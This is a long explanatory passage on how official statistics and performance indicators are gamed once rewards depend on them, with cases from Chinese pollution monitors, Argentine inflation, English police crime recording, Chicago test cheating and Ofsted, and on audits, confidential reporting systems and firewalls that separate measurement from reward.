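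Local officials could no longer change the numbers, but they still had access to the sensors. Some had staff spray water near the sensors to lower the readings. In Xi'an, officials stuffed cotton or gauze into the samplers, and sometimes removed it when the readings began to look too low. In 2016, the central government therefore hired six private firms to run the stations. It chose the firms, paid them directly and assigned each one cities scattered across several provinces, so that none would get too close to local politicians. This was a good design by the standards of the Gujarat trial.

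City governments got around the reform by buying other things from the same firms. Fisman, Wang and Ye (2026) found in *Strategic Capture of Monitors* that the chance of a city giving a contract to the firm monitoring it rose by 16.6 percentage points after the reform, from a base of 12.5%. This happened only where the city's leader was still young enough for promotion. After such a contract, reported levels of finer particles fell by about 6%, while satellite readings did not change. Fisman and colleagues told a 2026 conference that officials also became 44% less likely to penalize polluters near a monitor than those farther away. By a rough calculation, these deals undid 65% to 130% of the reform's improvement in the cities that made them.

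Cities might innocently buy from these firms because they need compatible equipment, but that seems unlikely to explain the purchases here. One of the central government's contracts listed the equipment its firm could use at the stations, and none of the six firms made any of it. One remedy would be to ban monitoring firms from selling anything else to the cities they monitor, though Fisman and his co-authors suspect that this would have discouraged firms from bidding. In Gujarat, the colleges that repeated the readings were not allowed to audit plants of that kind, so they had no such business to lose. The "Pays" row of the table should therefore cover all the money that passes between the two sides, including contracts unrelated to measurement.

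### Argentina, Greece and the World Bank

Argentina's government replaced the director of the national statistical office's price index in early 2007, after she had allegedly refused to name the shops in the sample. Official inflation then stayed suspiciously low. The economist Alberto Cavallo collected prices from the websites of large supermarkets, and between October 2007 and March 2011 his index rose by about 20% a year, compared with about 8% for the official one. The same method tracked official inflation fairly well in Brazil, Chile and Colombia, so the use of online prices does not explain the gap in Argentina.

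Prices rise by 73% in three years at 20% annual inflation, compared with 26% at 8%. The government had issued bonds that paid according to official inflation, so the lower figure saved it money at its lenders' expense. In 2011 it fined private economists for publishing higher estimates. Opposition members of Congress, who had legal immunity, then began to publish the average of those estimates. The International Monetary Fund censured Argentina in 2013, and a new government suspended the index at the end of 2015 and started another the following year. Argentina had a statistics law and trained statisticians throughout, but they could not protect the index once the government was willing to remove people who resisted.

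A chief statistician in Greece got into trouble for publishing honest figures. In spring 2009 the government forecast a budget deficit of 3.7% of GDP for that year. Andreas Georgiou took over the national statistical office in August 2010, and that November the office put the 2009 deficit at 15.4%. Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office, had repeatedly questioned earlier Greek figures but accepted his without reservation.

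Prosecutors charged Georgiou with inflating the deficit at the country's expense. Courts rejected the charge more than once, but the case did not end until 2019. In 2017, a court also gave him a two-year suspended sentence for breach of duty because he had sent the figures to Eurostat without letting his office's board vote on them. He had a strong case that he was following the rules, since the European code of practice makes the head of a statistical office solely responsible for its methods and releases. In 2023, the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Greece had violated his right to a fair trial. Georgiou had served a full term, which the usual safeguards against dismissal are meant to guarantee, but those safeguards do not protect a statistician from years in court afterwards. Anyone assessing an office should therefore also consider the risk of prosecution.

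The World Bank's *Doing Business* report ranked 190 economies by how easy their regulations made it to run a firm. Governments treated it as a target. In 2012, for example, Russia's president set a goal of climbing from 120th place to 20th by 2018. No single government controlled the ranking, but governments own the Bank and borrow from it, and some paid it for advice on improving their scores.

In 2021, a law firm hired by the Bank reported that senior managers had pressed staff to find changes that would raise China's ranking in the 2018 edition, while the Bank was asking its member governments for more capital. The changes moved China from 85th to 78th, the same rank as the year before. The Bank's former chief executive rejected the findings about her role. The Bank had also found irregularities in the data for Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Azerbaijan, and it ended the series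 in September 2021.

Its successor, *Business Ready*, first appeared in 2024. The Bank now publishes the detailed data and calculations behind the scores, so outsiders can recompute them, and a manager who wanted to change one country's score would have to alter data that everyone can see. The Bank also dropped the single overall ranking, which makes each score less valuable to a government, although any newspaper can still combine the scores into a ranking.

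Another change deals with gaming by governments. *Doing Business* had relied mostly on experts' descriptions of the rules for a standard firm in a country's largest city, or its two largest cities in very populous countries. India could therefore improve its rank by concentrating on Mumbai and Delhi. *Business Ready* adds surveys of actual firms, and a law that nobody applies is less likely to improve their answers.

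### Why price indices can survive as targets

Official inflation figures can remain trustworthy even when much depends on them, despite Argentina's experience. Dozens of central banks have an inflation target, and in most of those countries people with money at stake still rely on the official index. In Britain, the governor of the Bank of England must write an open letter to the finance minister whenever inflation is more than one percentage point away from the 2% target.

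A central bank has no easy way to lower the price index. It doesn't collect the prices or employ the people who do, so in practice it has to change interest rates and wait. The shops that supply the prices mostly have no stake in the result. By contrast, a teacher whose evaluation depends on test scores can easily raise them by drilling students on likely questions. The index is also close to what the central bank is supposed to control, whereas the money supply in Goodhart's example was only a predictor of it.

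A government whose pension and bond payments rise with the price index gains from a low figure, while pensioners and bondholders gain from a high one. Either side can hire economists to check the index, and outsiders can collect prices themselves, as Cavallo did. Such checks did not stop the Argentine government from falsifying its index, but they meant few people believed the result for long. Outsiders would find it much harder to produce their own estimates of reading ability or hospital safety.

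Becoming a target therefore does not ruin an indicator by itself. The damage seems to depend on whether the people who gain from a change can manipulate the data, or the thing measured, more easily than they can make a real improvement. A central bank can usually move the figure only by making a real improvement, but a government has other options. During the Second World War, British wages tended to follow an outdated cost-of-living index, and the government held the index down by subsidizing foods that had a large weight in it. The statisticians recorded the prices correctly, and shoppers really did pay less for those foods, so the low figure was right about the prices in the index but misleading about the general cost of living. Even a fully independent statistical office would not have changed that.

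When a lot of money depends on an indicator, even an independent office can lose some control over its own methods. British statisticians have long considered the Retail Prices Index a poor measure because its formula tends to overstate inflation, and in 2013 it lost its status as an approved National Statistic. But many government bonds pay according to the index, and the law required the finance minister's consent for a change that would hurt bondholders. When the UK Statistics Authority asked to correct the index, the minister agreed only to a change from 2030. The office therefore has to keep publishing a number that it advises people not to use, although bondholders had a fair claim to the terms they had bought.

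### The United States since August 2025

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes its first estimate of monthly job growth before all employers have replied, and revises it as the late replies arrive. On August 1, 2025, it reported weak growth for July and cut its estimates for May and June by 258,000 jobs in total. President Donald Trump called the figures "rigged", according to the Economic Policy Institute's *Firing BLS Commissioner Erika McEntarfer*. The same day, he dismissed the commissioner, who was in the second year of a four-year term. William Beach, whom Trump had appointed to the post in 2019, called the dismissal "groundless", according to Fortune (2025).

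The accusation made little sense. The American Statistical Association's *The Nation's Data at Risk* (2025) explains that the commissioner has no role in producing the job estimates and doesn't see them until shortly before release. That arrangement probably also protected the figures afterwards, since a more compliant commissioner could not easily have changed them.

Mutikani (2026), reporting for Reuters, found no evidence of manipulation in the year after Trump fired McEntarfer. Trump first nominated a conservative critic of the bureau as her successor, but withdrew the nomination when some Republicans objected. The Senate confirmed Brett Matsumoto, an economist from the bureau's own staff, by 51 votes to 47 on August 7, 2026. Hours earlier, the bureau had published its largest downward revisions since the ones that led to McEntarfer's firing. Staff who were shading the figures to please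 the president would have been unlikely to publish such revisions, especially on the morning of the vote.

Public trust may still have suffered. In the association's report, Bowen, Citro and colleagues (2025) found that the share of American adults who tended to trust federal statistics fell from 57% in June 2025 to 52% in September. Their polls can't show how much of the fall came from the dismissal and how much from the president's claim that the numbers were false.

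The figures have also become less complete, mostly for reasons unrelated to who runs the bureau. The American Statistical Association (2026) lists skilled staff and an adequate budget as critical supports for an agency, alongside professional autonomy and help from its parent department. In 2025 the bureau reduced its sample of consumer prices and stopped publishing about 350 producer price indices because it lacked resources. A 43-day government shutdown then left the country without an unemployment rate for October, for the first time in the bureau's history. At the start of 2026, by Mutikani's account, more than a third of senior posts were vacant. Someone could hide a good deal of bad news by cutting budgets, and the cuts would be hard to distinguish from ordinary saving.

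Officials at the Commerce Department, which contains the Census Bureau and the agency that calculates GDP, weakened a written safeguard. The department's scientific integrity policy had prohibited officials from interfering in data collection and analysis without scientific justification, and had included a commitment that findings would not be "suppressed, delayed, or altered for political purposes". NPR's *Trump officials cut political interference ban after unusual Census Bureau report* (2026) reported that the department had removed this language without announcing it, in a revision dated August 19, 2026. A day earlier, the Census Bureau had published an unsigned report about voting by non-citizens, from a team with ties to a think tank founded by former Trump officials.

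The department did not answer NPR's questions, so its reasons are unknown. A government-wide regulation still requires statistical agencies to keep their data free from undue influence, but employees who want to resist an order now have one fewer rule to cite. The earlier wording was only 19 months old and the department could delete it without asking anyone, which is a good reason to put such protections in a statute.

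The education statistics agency runs the national school assessment that exposed the inflated Texas scores. *Institute of Education Sciences*, published on December 1, 2026 by GAO, the congressional audit office, reports that the agency went from 104 employees to 12 between January 2025 and January 2026. The institute that contains it lost 170 of its 192 staff. The Education Department also terminated 108 of the institute's contracts without consulting the acting director. The department had decided that 20 people could do everything the law required, but within months the institute was hiring again, and at least seven of its new hires were people it had just laid off.

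New recruits will not easily replace what the former staff knew. Grim, Snyder and Arora (2026) surveyed 71 people who had left the statistics agency for *No One to Hand It To*. More than two-thirds said they had known things about their work that at most two colleagues also knew, and they had about ten days to hand over before losing access to their computers. Some of the people who produced the survey were former agency staff who also answered it, so they were not neutral. Still, a long-running test depends on people who remember how earlier staff sampled schools and linked one year's scores to the next. If those people leave, the trend can break even if nobody tampers with it.

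### Suppliers beyond an independent office's control

Britain's formal arrangements look better than America's. The UK Statistics Authority, which oversees ONS, answers to Parliament rather than to a minister. But ONS's employment figures became so unreliable that it had to suspend some of them in October 2023, because only about 17% of the households it approached were answering the underlying survey. A 2025 review by Robert Devereux, a former senior civil servant, put most of the blame for the problems in economic statistics on ONS's own management. In November 2026, the Royal Statistical Society (2026) was still urging a new National Statistician to focus first on bringing economic statistics up to "the required standard".

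Political independence could not make households answer surveys, and it may have let the problem last longer, since few people outside ONS could insist on a fix. It also could not guarantee the accuracy of the data ONS receives from the rest of government. In 2025, ONS overstated annual inflation for April by 0.1 percentage points because the transport department had supplied wrong figures on vehicle tax. The error was accidental, but an official who wanted to mislead ONS could have supplied false figures in the same way.

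An independent office protects well against a minister, or its own managers, changing a number after the data have come in, but poorly against manipulation by the people who supply the data. Gujarat's plants could run their filters on audit days, and Chinese officials could put gauze in a sampler that reported straight to the capital. Where the supplier's own performance is at stake, the office's reputation can make gamed figures more credible.

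For years, police forces in England and Wales worked under pressure to reduce recorded crime while also deciding which of the public's reports to record as crimes. ONS published the totals correctly, but the separate crime survey, which asks people whether they have been victims, suggested that the police figures were falling too fast. In January 2014 the UK Statistics Authority withdrew the National Statistics label from the police figures because of growing evidence that forces were failing to record offences. This warned readers, but to find the missing crimes, somebody had to go to the police forces and compare the calls they had received with the crimes they had recorded.

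## Checking indicators by inspection and qualitative audit

Auditors can trace records to their source, for example by comparing the calls a police force received with the crimes it recorded. They can also repeat a measurement, as the engineering colleges did in Gujarat, or watch and talk to people to find out what a number leaves out.

### How to trace, repeat and observe

To trace records, an auditor:

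1. finds the earliest trace of each event that the people being judged can't easily change, such as the recording of an emergency call;
2. draws a random sample of those traces and follows each one forward to the published total, which reveals events that somebody left out;
3. draws another sample from the published total and follows each entry back to its source, which reveals entries that somebody invented;
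4. has a second auditor check some of the decisions, and lets the audited body dispute them.

The errors an audit finds depend on whether it starts from the records or from the original reports. Suppose people report 100 crimes to a police force, which records 80 of them, plus five incidents that weren't crimes. An auditor who starts from the 85 records will find the five false ones but none of the 20 missing crimes. To find those, the auditor has to start from the 100 reported crimes, which won't reveal the five false records.

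Tracing doesn't help when the source is wrong. If a teacher changes a student's answer sheet, the sheet will match the reported score, so the auditor has to test the student again. Outsiders should give the second test before the student has had time to learn or forget much. They should also retest some randomly chosen students whom nobody suspects, because scores can change on a second attempt even without cheating.

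Neither method will show that a hospital that reports its waiting times accurately leaves its patients thirsty. Inspectors have to visit and look, preferably unannounced and sometimes at night. They should talk to staff and patients separately, with no manager present, and ask open questions before turning to anything the indicator covers. A specific incident, with a date and a place, is more useful than a general complaint because inspectors can use records or a survey to check how often the same thing happens.

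Auditors can rarely check everything. They find more problems per visit by going where the data look odd, but a random sample shows how common a problem is. An auditor who visits 100 suspicious clinics and finds false records at 60 has learned almost nothing about the other clinics, so it helps to choose some clinics at random.

### Recorded crime in England and Wales

From 1981 to 1999, according to the Police Foundation's *Crime is up* (2018), police in England and Wales recorded between five and six of every ten crimes that crime survey respondents said the police knew about. In April 2002, a new national standard required officers to rely on the victim's account rather than their own opinion of it. The ratio rose to a peak of about nine in ten in 2003/04, then slipped for nearly a decade.

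In the same period, the government introduced central targets for cutting crime, which gave officers a stronger reason not to record crimes even though the recording rules had become stricter. Full Fact's *Q&A* notes that after 2006/07, police-recorded crime fell twice as much as similar crimes in the survey. ONS interpreted the growing gap as a sign that police were gradually complying less with the recording rules. Channel 4 (2014) reported that James Patrick, then a police constable, told a committee of MPs in 2013 that London's crime figures were manipulated.

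The figures lost their quality mark in January 2014, a month before the police inspectorate began auditing the forces' records. HMIC's *Crime Recording* (2014) describes the audit. Inspectors first visited all 43 forces to learn how reports of crime came in, and found that about 92% of recorded crimes came through control rooms or crime-recording centres, where auditors could trace them. They took their sample from the year to October 2013, before they had announced the inspection, so that forces could not have changed how they recorded crime because of it.

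They also chose incidents by the label staff first gave them. If a call handler opened a case as a burglary and someone later closed it as a "suspicious incident", a sample based on the final label would have missed it. Auditors then listened to the calls, some longer than 45 minutes, decided whether the rules required a crime record and looked for one.

The police had failed to record 19% of the 6,880 crimes in the sample, which implies that more than 800,000 crimes a year went unrecorded. The rate was 33% for violent crimes and 26% for sexual offences. HMIC also reviewed 3,246 cancelled crime records and found that the police had cancelled 664 of them wrongly, including over 200 for rape. The true rate of under-recording was probably a little higher, because a smaller check suggested that forces were worse at recording crimes reported by other routes.

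The sample was too small to judge individual forces. An even split would have given each force about 160 crimes and a margin of error of roughly $1.96\sqrt{0.81 \times 0.19/160} \approx 6$ percentage points. Reducing the margin to 5 points would have taken about 240 crimes per force, or more than 10,000 in total. HMIC said it couldn't afford large enough samples.

Inspectors found little hard evidence of dishonesty and mainly blamed weak supervision and poor knowledge of the rules. But officers who didn't know the rules should also have recorded some incidents that weren't crimes, and inspectors had found no such case in nearly 3,000 incidents from eight forces. Ignorance alone doesn't explain these one-sided errors. Pressure to show falling crime would explain them, but so would a wish to avoid paperwork. In the inspectorate's survey of over 17,000 officers and staff, 39% of those who made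 recording decisions reported performance and other pressures, according to Public Sector Executive.

Repeated inspection improved recording. From 2016 the inspectorate took samples large enough to grade each force. *How effectively do the police record crime?*, published in 2025 by the inspectorate, now called HMICFRS, estimates that forces recorded 80.5% of reported crime in 2014 and 94.8% in 2023–25. For violent crime, the figure rose from 66.9% to 93.6%. Recording was still weak in cases that officers closed as antisocial behaviour against a particular person, where they had recorded only 51.9% of the crimes involved.

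Some forces also began to record too much. The Office for Statistics Regulation's *The quality of police recorded crime statistics for England and Wales* (2024) describes an attitude of "better record a crime in case HMICFRS fails us". The 2014 audit had checked whether reports were recorded as crimes, but it hadn't looked for false entries because earlier checks had found almost none. By 2021–25, inspectors judged that about 2.3% of recorded crimes had been recorded unnecessarily. This error was small compared with the under-recording it replaced, but it arose because forces had started to treat the inspection as a target.

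More accurate recording also made the trend misleading. If reported crime had stayed constant, the rise in accuracy from 80.5% to 94.8% would have raised recorded crime by 18%, and recorded violence by 40%. The Ministry of Justice's *Criminal justice statistics March 2026* puts recorded crime, excluding fraud, at 3.90 million in the year to March 2016 and 5.24 million in the latest year, a rise of 34%. Fewer missed crimes could account for at most about half of this increase. Changes in counting rules and police activity also affect the total.

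The survey shows crime falling over the same period. By the year to March 2024, the police were recording 63% more crimes of comparable types than the survey suggested they knew about. ONS attributes part of this difference to crimes the survey leaves out, such as those against businesses and children. The survey also undercounts domestic violence and caps how many repeat incidents it counts for one victim. These gaps make the survey's total too low but don't necessarily distort its trend.

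The survey also had quality problems. According to ONS (2024), it lost its accreditation in July 2022, at ONS's request, because fewer people were agreeing to interviews, and regained it in October 2024. Neither series was accredited in between, and the police figures were still unaccredited when ONS's *Crime in England and Wales* (2026) came out in July.

ONS prefers the survey for long-term trends in violence and theft, and police data for homicide, robbery and offences involving weapons. Even the preferred source needs careful interpretation. *Lawless Britain* (Nelson, 2026) reports that recorded robbery of businesses rose by 67%, mostly because police have had to count violent shop theft as robbery since April 2025.

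The inspectorate now checks crime recording as part of its broader inspections and says it will consider a full audit of a force if it has concerns about one. This saves money, but unless the inspectorate keeps some random checks, nobody will know the national accuracy rate. The Office for Statistics Regulation points out that inspection reports are the only source of information on recording accuracy for most forces.

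### Using statistics to choose which classrooms to retest

School officials in Chicago suspected that some teachers were changing students' answers, but they had thousands of classrooms to check. In *Rotten Apples* (2003), Jacob and Levitt worked out how to choose which ones to investigate, using every answer that students in grades 3 to 7 had given on the city's tests from 1993 to 2000.

They looked first for classes whose scores jumped and then fell back, since students don't keep knowledge they never had. They ranked each class's average gain from 0 to 1 against other classes in the same grade, subject and year. If $g_t$ is the rank this year and $g_{t+1}$ is the same students' rank next year, then

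$$\text{SCORE} = g_t^2 + (1 - g_{t+1})^2$$

A class that ranks 0.95 one year and 0.05 the next scores 1.81. A class with an excellent teacher might rank 0.95 and then 0.60, and would score only 1.06.

They then looked for four odd patterns in the answers:

- a block of consecutive questions that many students answered identically, when their past results made those answers unlikely;
- an unusual similarity between students' answers across the whole test;
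- a similarity that was very strong on some questions and ordinary on others;
- students who got hard questions right and easy ones wrong, compared with others who had the same total score.

In most classes, suspicious score jumps had very little to do with suspicious answers. But among the classes with the most suspicious answers, the share with suspicious score jumps rose steeply. Jacob and Levitt attributed the excess to cheating, which they estimated occurred in about 4 to 5% of classrooms each year. After 1996, when the city began putting schools with poor reading scores on probation, cheating increased in low-achieving classes but not in others.

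A suspicious pattern isn't proof in any one case. If the two signs were unrelated in honest classes, 0.25% of those classes (5% × 5%) would be in the top 5% on both by chance. A little over 1% of all classes met both criteria, so perhaps a fifth of the classes flagged this way on a given test were innocent.

In spring 2002 the city let the researchers retest over 100 classrooms under secure conditions, a few weeks after the official test. They couldn't wait for the next year's scores, so they chose classes by their answers and that year's gains. The table shows reading gains since the previous spring, in the test's own score units:

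| Classes retested | Gain on official test | Gain on retest |
|---|---|---|
| Large gains and suspicious answers | 28.8 | 12.6 |
| Ordinary gains and suspicious answers | 16.6 | 7.8 |
| Large gains and normal answers | 20.6 | 21.1 |
| Chosen at random (reading and mathematics combined) | 14.5 | 12.2 |

The randomly chosen classes lost 2.3 points, roughly the drop expected of an honest class on a retest, while the classes most suspected of cheating lost 16.2 points. The classes with large gains and normal answers lost nothing, so the retest cleared some very good teachers as well as exposing cheats. The mathematics results were similar, but the differences were smaller. The city used the retest results to begin disciplinary action against a number of teachers, principals and other staff.

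The method mostly catches crude cheating. When Jacob and Levitt tested it by altering real answer sheets, it detected the cheating only 4% of the time when three answers were changed for a quarter of a class. Even when six answers were changed for half the class, it missed the cheating more than 40% of the time. A district that audits only flagged classes will therefore miss most moderate cheating, and a teacher who knows the method can avoid detection by spreading the changes around.

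### What patients and families knew in Mid Staffordshire

Statistics also helped to direct inspectors to Stafford Hospital in the English Midlands, but patients and their families had to explain what was wrong there. In February 2008 the trust that ran the hospital, Mid Staffordshire, became a foundation trust, a status reserved for hospitals that regulators considered well run. The health regulator's annual ratings, which relied heavily on trusts' own declarations that they met the required standards, had not identified Stafford as failing.

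One indicator, published in 2007, showed about 27% more deaths than expected for the kind of patients the hospital treated. Managers blamed the way staff had coded the patients' illnesses, which was plausible but also convenient. Meanwhile Julie Bailey, whose mother had died in the hospital, organized a campaign of relatives. The regulator opened an investigation in March 2008 after further warnings in the mortality data.

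Its inspectors found that receptionists with no clinical training were deciding how urgently A&E patients needed care. Managers had also moved doctors from seriously ill patients to people with minor complaints about to exceed the four-hour limit. The barrister Robert Francis then chaired two inquiries, which reported in 2010 and 2013. More than 900 patients and relatives contacted the first inquiry. They described patients lying in soiled sheets, water left out of reach, and meals taken away uneaten because nobody had helped the patient to eat. An A&E nurse, Helene Donnelly, said staff had been under pressure to falsify waiting times.

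People who contact an inquiry aren't a random sample, so their evidence can't show what share of patients suffered. Francis also warned against turning the mortality figures into a number of avoidable deaths, though newspapers did so. But deciding that receptionists shouldn't be assessing emergencies didn't require a rate. And before the inquiries, nobody could have calculated how often water was left out of patients' reach, because nobody had thought to count it.

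*Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI* (Thomas and Uminsky, 2020) quotes the data scientist Chris Wiggins, who points out that designers can't foresee everything users will experience and so can't know in advance what to measure. The paper recommends using several measures, combining them with qualitative accounts, and involving the people most affected. Thomas and Uminsky consider this especially important for AI, because developers train a model by optimizing a measured quantity.

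In one of their examples, officials dismissed a teacher on the basis of an algorithm, although people who knew her work had called her creative and motivating. Honest teachers are at particular risk, they note, when a colleague cheated the year before and students' scores fall back to normal. Jacob and Levitt used such a fall as evidence that the earlier teacher had cheated, but a simple formula counts it against the later one. Someone who had watched both teachers' lessons might have noticed the mistake.

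Thomas and Uminsky rely on examples and don't test whether organizations that collect qualitative accounts make better decisions. Mid Staffordshire also shows that collecting accounts is not enough. The hospital received complaints for years, but its board saw them mainly as statistics, without the detail that made them useful.

### When schools prepare for the inspector

Ofsted, England's school inspectorate, combines test results with observation and interviews, and its judgements have had high stakes. For decades it gave each school a single overall grade. The last set of grades was outstanding, good, requires improvement and inadequate. Head teachers could lose their jobs over a bad grade, and estate agents advertised homes as being near outstanding schools.

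Ofsted used to give schools six to ten weeks' notice of an inspection, and schools spent much of that time preparing. The economist Leslie Rosenthal found that in the 1990s a school's exam results fell slightly in the year it was inspected. Ofsted cut the notice to a few days in 2005 and to about half a day in 2012, which left schools less time to change what inspectors would see. Many schools responded by preparing all year and paying consultants for mock inspections. Ofsted eventually had to publish a list of things it did not want, such as lesson plans in a set format, because head teachers were demanding them from teachers in Ofsted's name.

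Short-notice inspection still seems to have done some good. Another economist, Iftikhar Hussain, compared primary schools that failed an inspection early in the school year with schools that failed after that year's tests. Students at the schools that failed early scored about a tenth of a standard deviation higher, and he found no sign that the schools had achieved this by gaming.

But inspectors don't always agree. In 2017 Ofsted had two inspectors separately assess each of 24 primary schools on the same day, and they reached the same decision at 22. That figure overstates their reliability, because they were mainly deciding whether a good school was still good, and if each had said yes to 80% of schools at random, they would have agreed 68% of the time. The researchers Christian Bokhove, John Jerrim and Sam Sims later found that inspectors on short contracts gave slightly more generous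 grades than Ofsted's permanent staff.

A grade also goes out of date. The government exempted outstanding schools from routine inspection between 2012 and 2020. When inspectors returned to several hundred of them in 2021–22, about four in five lost the top grade. That result overstates the decline, because Ofsted had changed its criteria and gave priority to the schools that had gone longest without a visit. But parents had been choosing schools by grades that were often more than ten years old.

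In January 2023 Ruth Perry, a head teacher in Reading, took her own life while waiting for Ofsted to publish a report that downgraded her school from outstanding to inadequate. Inspectors had rated most aspects of the school good, but graded it inadequate overall because of problems with its safeguarding of children. A coroner found that the inspection had contributed to her death. The government abolished the single grade for state schools in September 2024.

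Since November 2025 Ofsted has issued report cards instead. Inspectors grade six main areas, such as inclusion, achievement, and attendance and behaviour, on a five-point scale from "urgent improvement" to "exceptional". They judge separately whether safeguarding meets the required standard. Parents can now see when a school teaches well but has poor attendance, which the single grade could hide. But inspectors have to make more and finer distinctions, and the old evidence on their consistency is little help in judging whether they can do so consistently. The stakes remain high because the government can still intervene in a school with very poor results.

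## Separating measurement from reward

A head teacher who tells an Ofsted inspector about a problem could lose their job over the resulting report. A firewall makes honesty safer by keeping what people report, or their test results, away from whoever decides on rewards and penalties.

### Laws, separate organizations, averages and delay

Some firewalls between measurement and reward are legal. Under the UN's Fundamental Principles of Official Statistics, adopted in 1994, statistical offices must keep data about individual people and firms strictly confidential and use them only for statistics. The US Confidential Information Protection and Statistical Efficiency Act of 2002 applies the same idea to data that federal agencies collect for statistics under a promise of confidentiality. Without the respondent's consent, officials can't use the data for regulation, law enforcement or anything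 else that affects that respondent's rights or benefits. A factory manager who reports output under such a promise doesn't have to worry that the tax office will read the form. An official who wilfully discloses the data can go to prison for up to five years.

These laws protect respondents as individuals but not as members of a group. If a survey shows that a town has grown richer, the town may lose a grant. A legislature can also lift the protection, as Congress did during the Second World War. The Census Bureau then gave the Secret Service the names and addresses of people of Japanese ancestry in the Washington area.

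A government can also give the data to a separate organization that has no power over the people it describes, publish only averages for large groups, or delay publication. The US government keeps individual census records closed for 72 years, but a much shorter delay can weaken an incentive. If 15% of head teachers leave their schools each year and the results come out five years late, the chance that a given head is still there is $0.85^5$, or 44%. However, the results are then five years old.

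### How much one school can gain

The size of an incentive depends on two things:

$$\text{incentive} = \text{reward per point} \times \text{points one actor can move the indicator}$$

Laws and separate organizations reduce the reward per point. Averages reduce the number of points that one actor can move.

Suppose a national test samples 350 schools of equal size, and one of them raises its own result by 20 points through drilling. The national figure rises by $20/350 \approx 0.057$ points. If the government paid each school £1,000 for every point on its own result, the drilling would earn the school £20,000. If it paid each school £1,000 for every point on the national figure, the school would earn £57. If the test draws its sample from 3,500 schools, and a school has to start drilling before it knows whether it is in the sample, its expected gain from the national figure falls to £5.70.

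Because the same division applies to honest work, a school that raised its result by 20 points through better teaching would also earn £57. It therefore needs some other reason to teach well, such as professional pride or an exam that does count.

Averages also give no protection against someone who can move all the schools at once. A minister who persuades every school to drill raises the national figure by the full 20 points, and the minister's career may depend on that figure. (A single AI tutor used in every school would be in the same position.)

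### Pilots who report their own mistakes

On December 1, 1974, a TWA airliner hit a mountaintop while approaching Dulles Airport near Washington, killing everyone on board. The crew had misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the mountain. They told their company, which warned its own pilots, but nobody had a way of warning other airlines.

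The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) wanted to collect incident reports from the whole industry, but it could also fine pilots and suspend their licences. NASA's *The Case for Confidential Incident Reporting Systems* says the FAA realized that pilots wouldn't trust a system it ran itself, so it asked NASA to run it instead. NASA does aviation research but has no power to punish anyone in the industry. Its Aviation Safety Reporting System opened in April 1976 with FAA funding.

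The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) sets out how it works:

1. A pilot, controller, mechanic or anyone else sends NASA a report, with their name on a separate strip.
2. NASA uses the strip to contact them if it needs more detail, then stamps it with the date and returns it without keeping a copy.
3. Analysts remove anything that could identify the people involved, and pass urgent hazards on quickly.
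4. The FAA can't use the report, or anything derived from it, to penalize anyone.

Reports about crimes and accidents are exceptions, and NASA passes them to the authorities with the names still attached.

The FAA may also hear about a pilot's mistake from someone else, such as a controller. It can then still find that the pilot broke a rule, but it won't impose a fine or suspension if the pilot reported the incident to NASA within ten days, with the stamped strip as proof. This protection applies only if the mistake was inadvertent and didn't involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence, and if the FAA hadn't found the pilot in violation during the previous five years. The immunity was once broader. The FAA tried to narrow it in the late 1970s because it thought the immunity hindered enforcement, but had to soften the change after strong objections from the industry.

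According to the FAA, nobody had breached the system's confidentiality under NASA's management as of 2021. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) counts over 2.3 million reports, which have led to more than 8,150 safety alerts.

This firewall includes a reward, but people earn it for reporting, whatever the report shows. The reward affects which reports NASA receives. A pilot who has just flown at the wrong altitude has a strong reason to file, while a mechanic who notices a confusing manual gains nothing by filing. NASA cautions that the reports are not a representative sample, and its *ASRS Database Online* adds that NASA does not verify them. If reports of near misses double, flying may have become more dangerous or pilots may have become more willing to report. The system is good at finding hazards, but the number of reports is a poor indicator of safety.

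### Ignored warnings in Washington

On January 29, 2025, an Army helicopter and an airliner collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing all 67 people on board. *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* (Homendy, 2026) described how much warning there had been. Homendy chairs the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents independently of the FAA.

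Between February 2020 and October 2024, airline pilots filed 85 reports of close calls between helicopters and airplanes near the airport through their companies' confidential programmes. NASA received others. Position data showed that airplanes and helicopters came within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically about 390 times a month. An automated FAA system flagged 874 events in the area between June 2022 and May 2025, but FAA reviewers classified none of them as a near collision. The reviewers mostly checked whether anyone had broken a rule, and they didn't normally look at voluntary reports.

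Some staff did use the reports. Controllers at the airport identified a hotspot where the collision later happened and proposed changes to the helicopter charts, but the FAA's air traffic organization resisted. Pilots could report safely, but their reports had changed very little.

Shielding controllers from the FAA's enforcement staff also didn't protect them from their own managers. According to the Washington Examiner's *NTSB* (2026), Jana Price, an NTSB specialist, told a hearing that employees feared reprisals and that managers often urged them not to file reports because these would reflect badly on the facility. Managers' concern for their facility's reputation was enough to make the number of reports a target, even without a bonus or league table.

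The NTSB recommended a public database of close encounters, with an objective definition of "close". Then in October 2026 the FAA made some other safety data less public. *FAA Shields Voluntary Safety Reports* (Ryan, 2026) describes the order, which generally exempts information from public records requests if companies and other outside groups share it voluntarily through a government–industry safety team. The order doesn't cover crimes, deliberate falsification or reckless conduct, and the FAA may still publish anonymous or aggregated findings.

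Publishing how close aircraft came to each other is compatible with keeping companies' voluntary reports secret. Radar records the distances whether or not anyone cooperates, so publishing them shouldn't lose much information. Companies could stop sharing voluntary reports if they expected newspapers to publish them. But when those reports are secret, outsiders will find it harder to tell whether the FAA is ignoring a warning again.

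### Separating performance reviews from pay at General Electric

A performance review is also a kind of measurement. The manager needs to know what is going wrong to help, but an employee who hopes for a raise has a reason to hide it. *Whither Performance Appraisal* calls the manager's roles of counsellor and judge "inherently incompatible".

General Electric tested separating performance reviews from salary discussions in the 1960s. In *Split Roles in Performance Appraisal* (1981, first published in 1965), Meyer, Kay and French studied 92 employees whose annual reviews covered both. Almost all considered themselves above average, so most heard worse news than they expected. They tended to respond defensively to criticism, and those who were criticized more tended to improve less. The company then introduced more frequent discussions of work and goals, without ratings, and moved salary to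 a separate meeting. Employees under the new system had a better opinion of their reviews and were more likely to act on them than employees under the old one.

The study is often cited as a reason to separate reviews from pay, but the new system also brought more meetings and gave employees more say over their goals, and either change could explain the improvement. In 1986, J. Bruce Prince and Edward Lawler tested the advice more directly. They found that discussing salary in a review meant to help employees develop did no harm and may have helped slightly.

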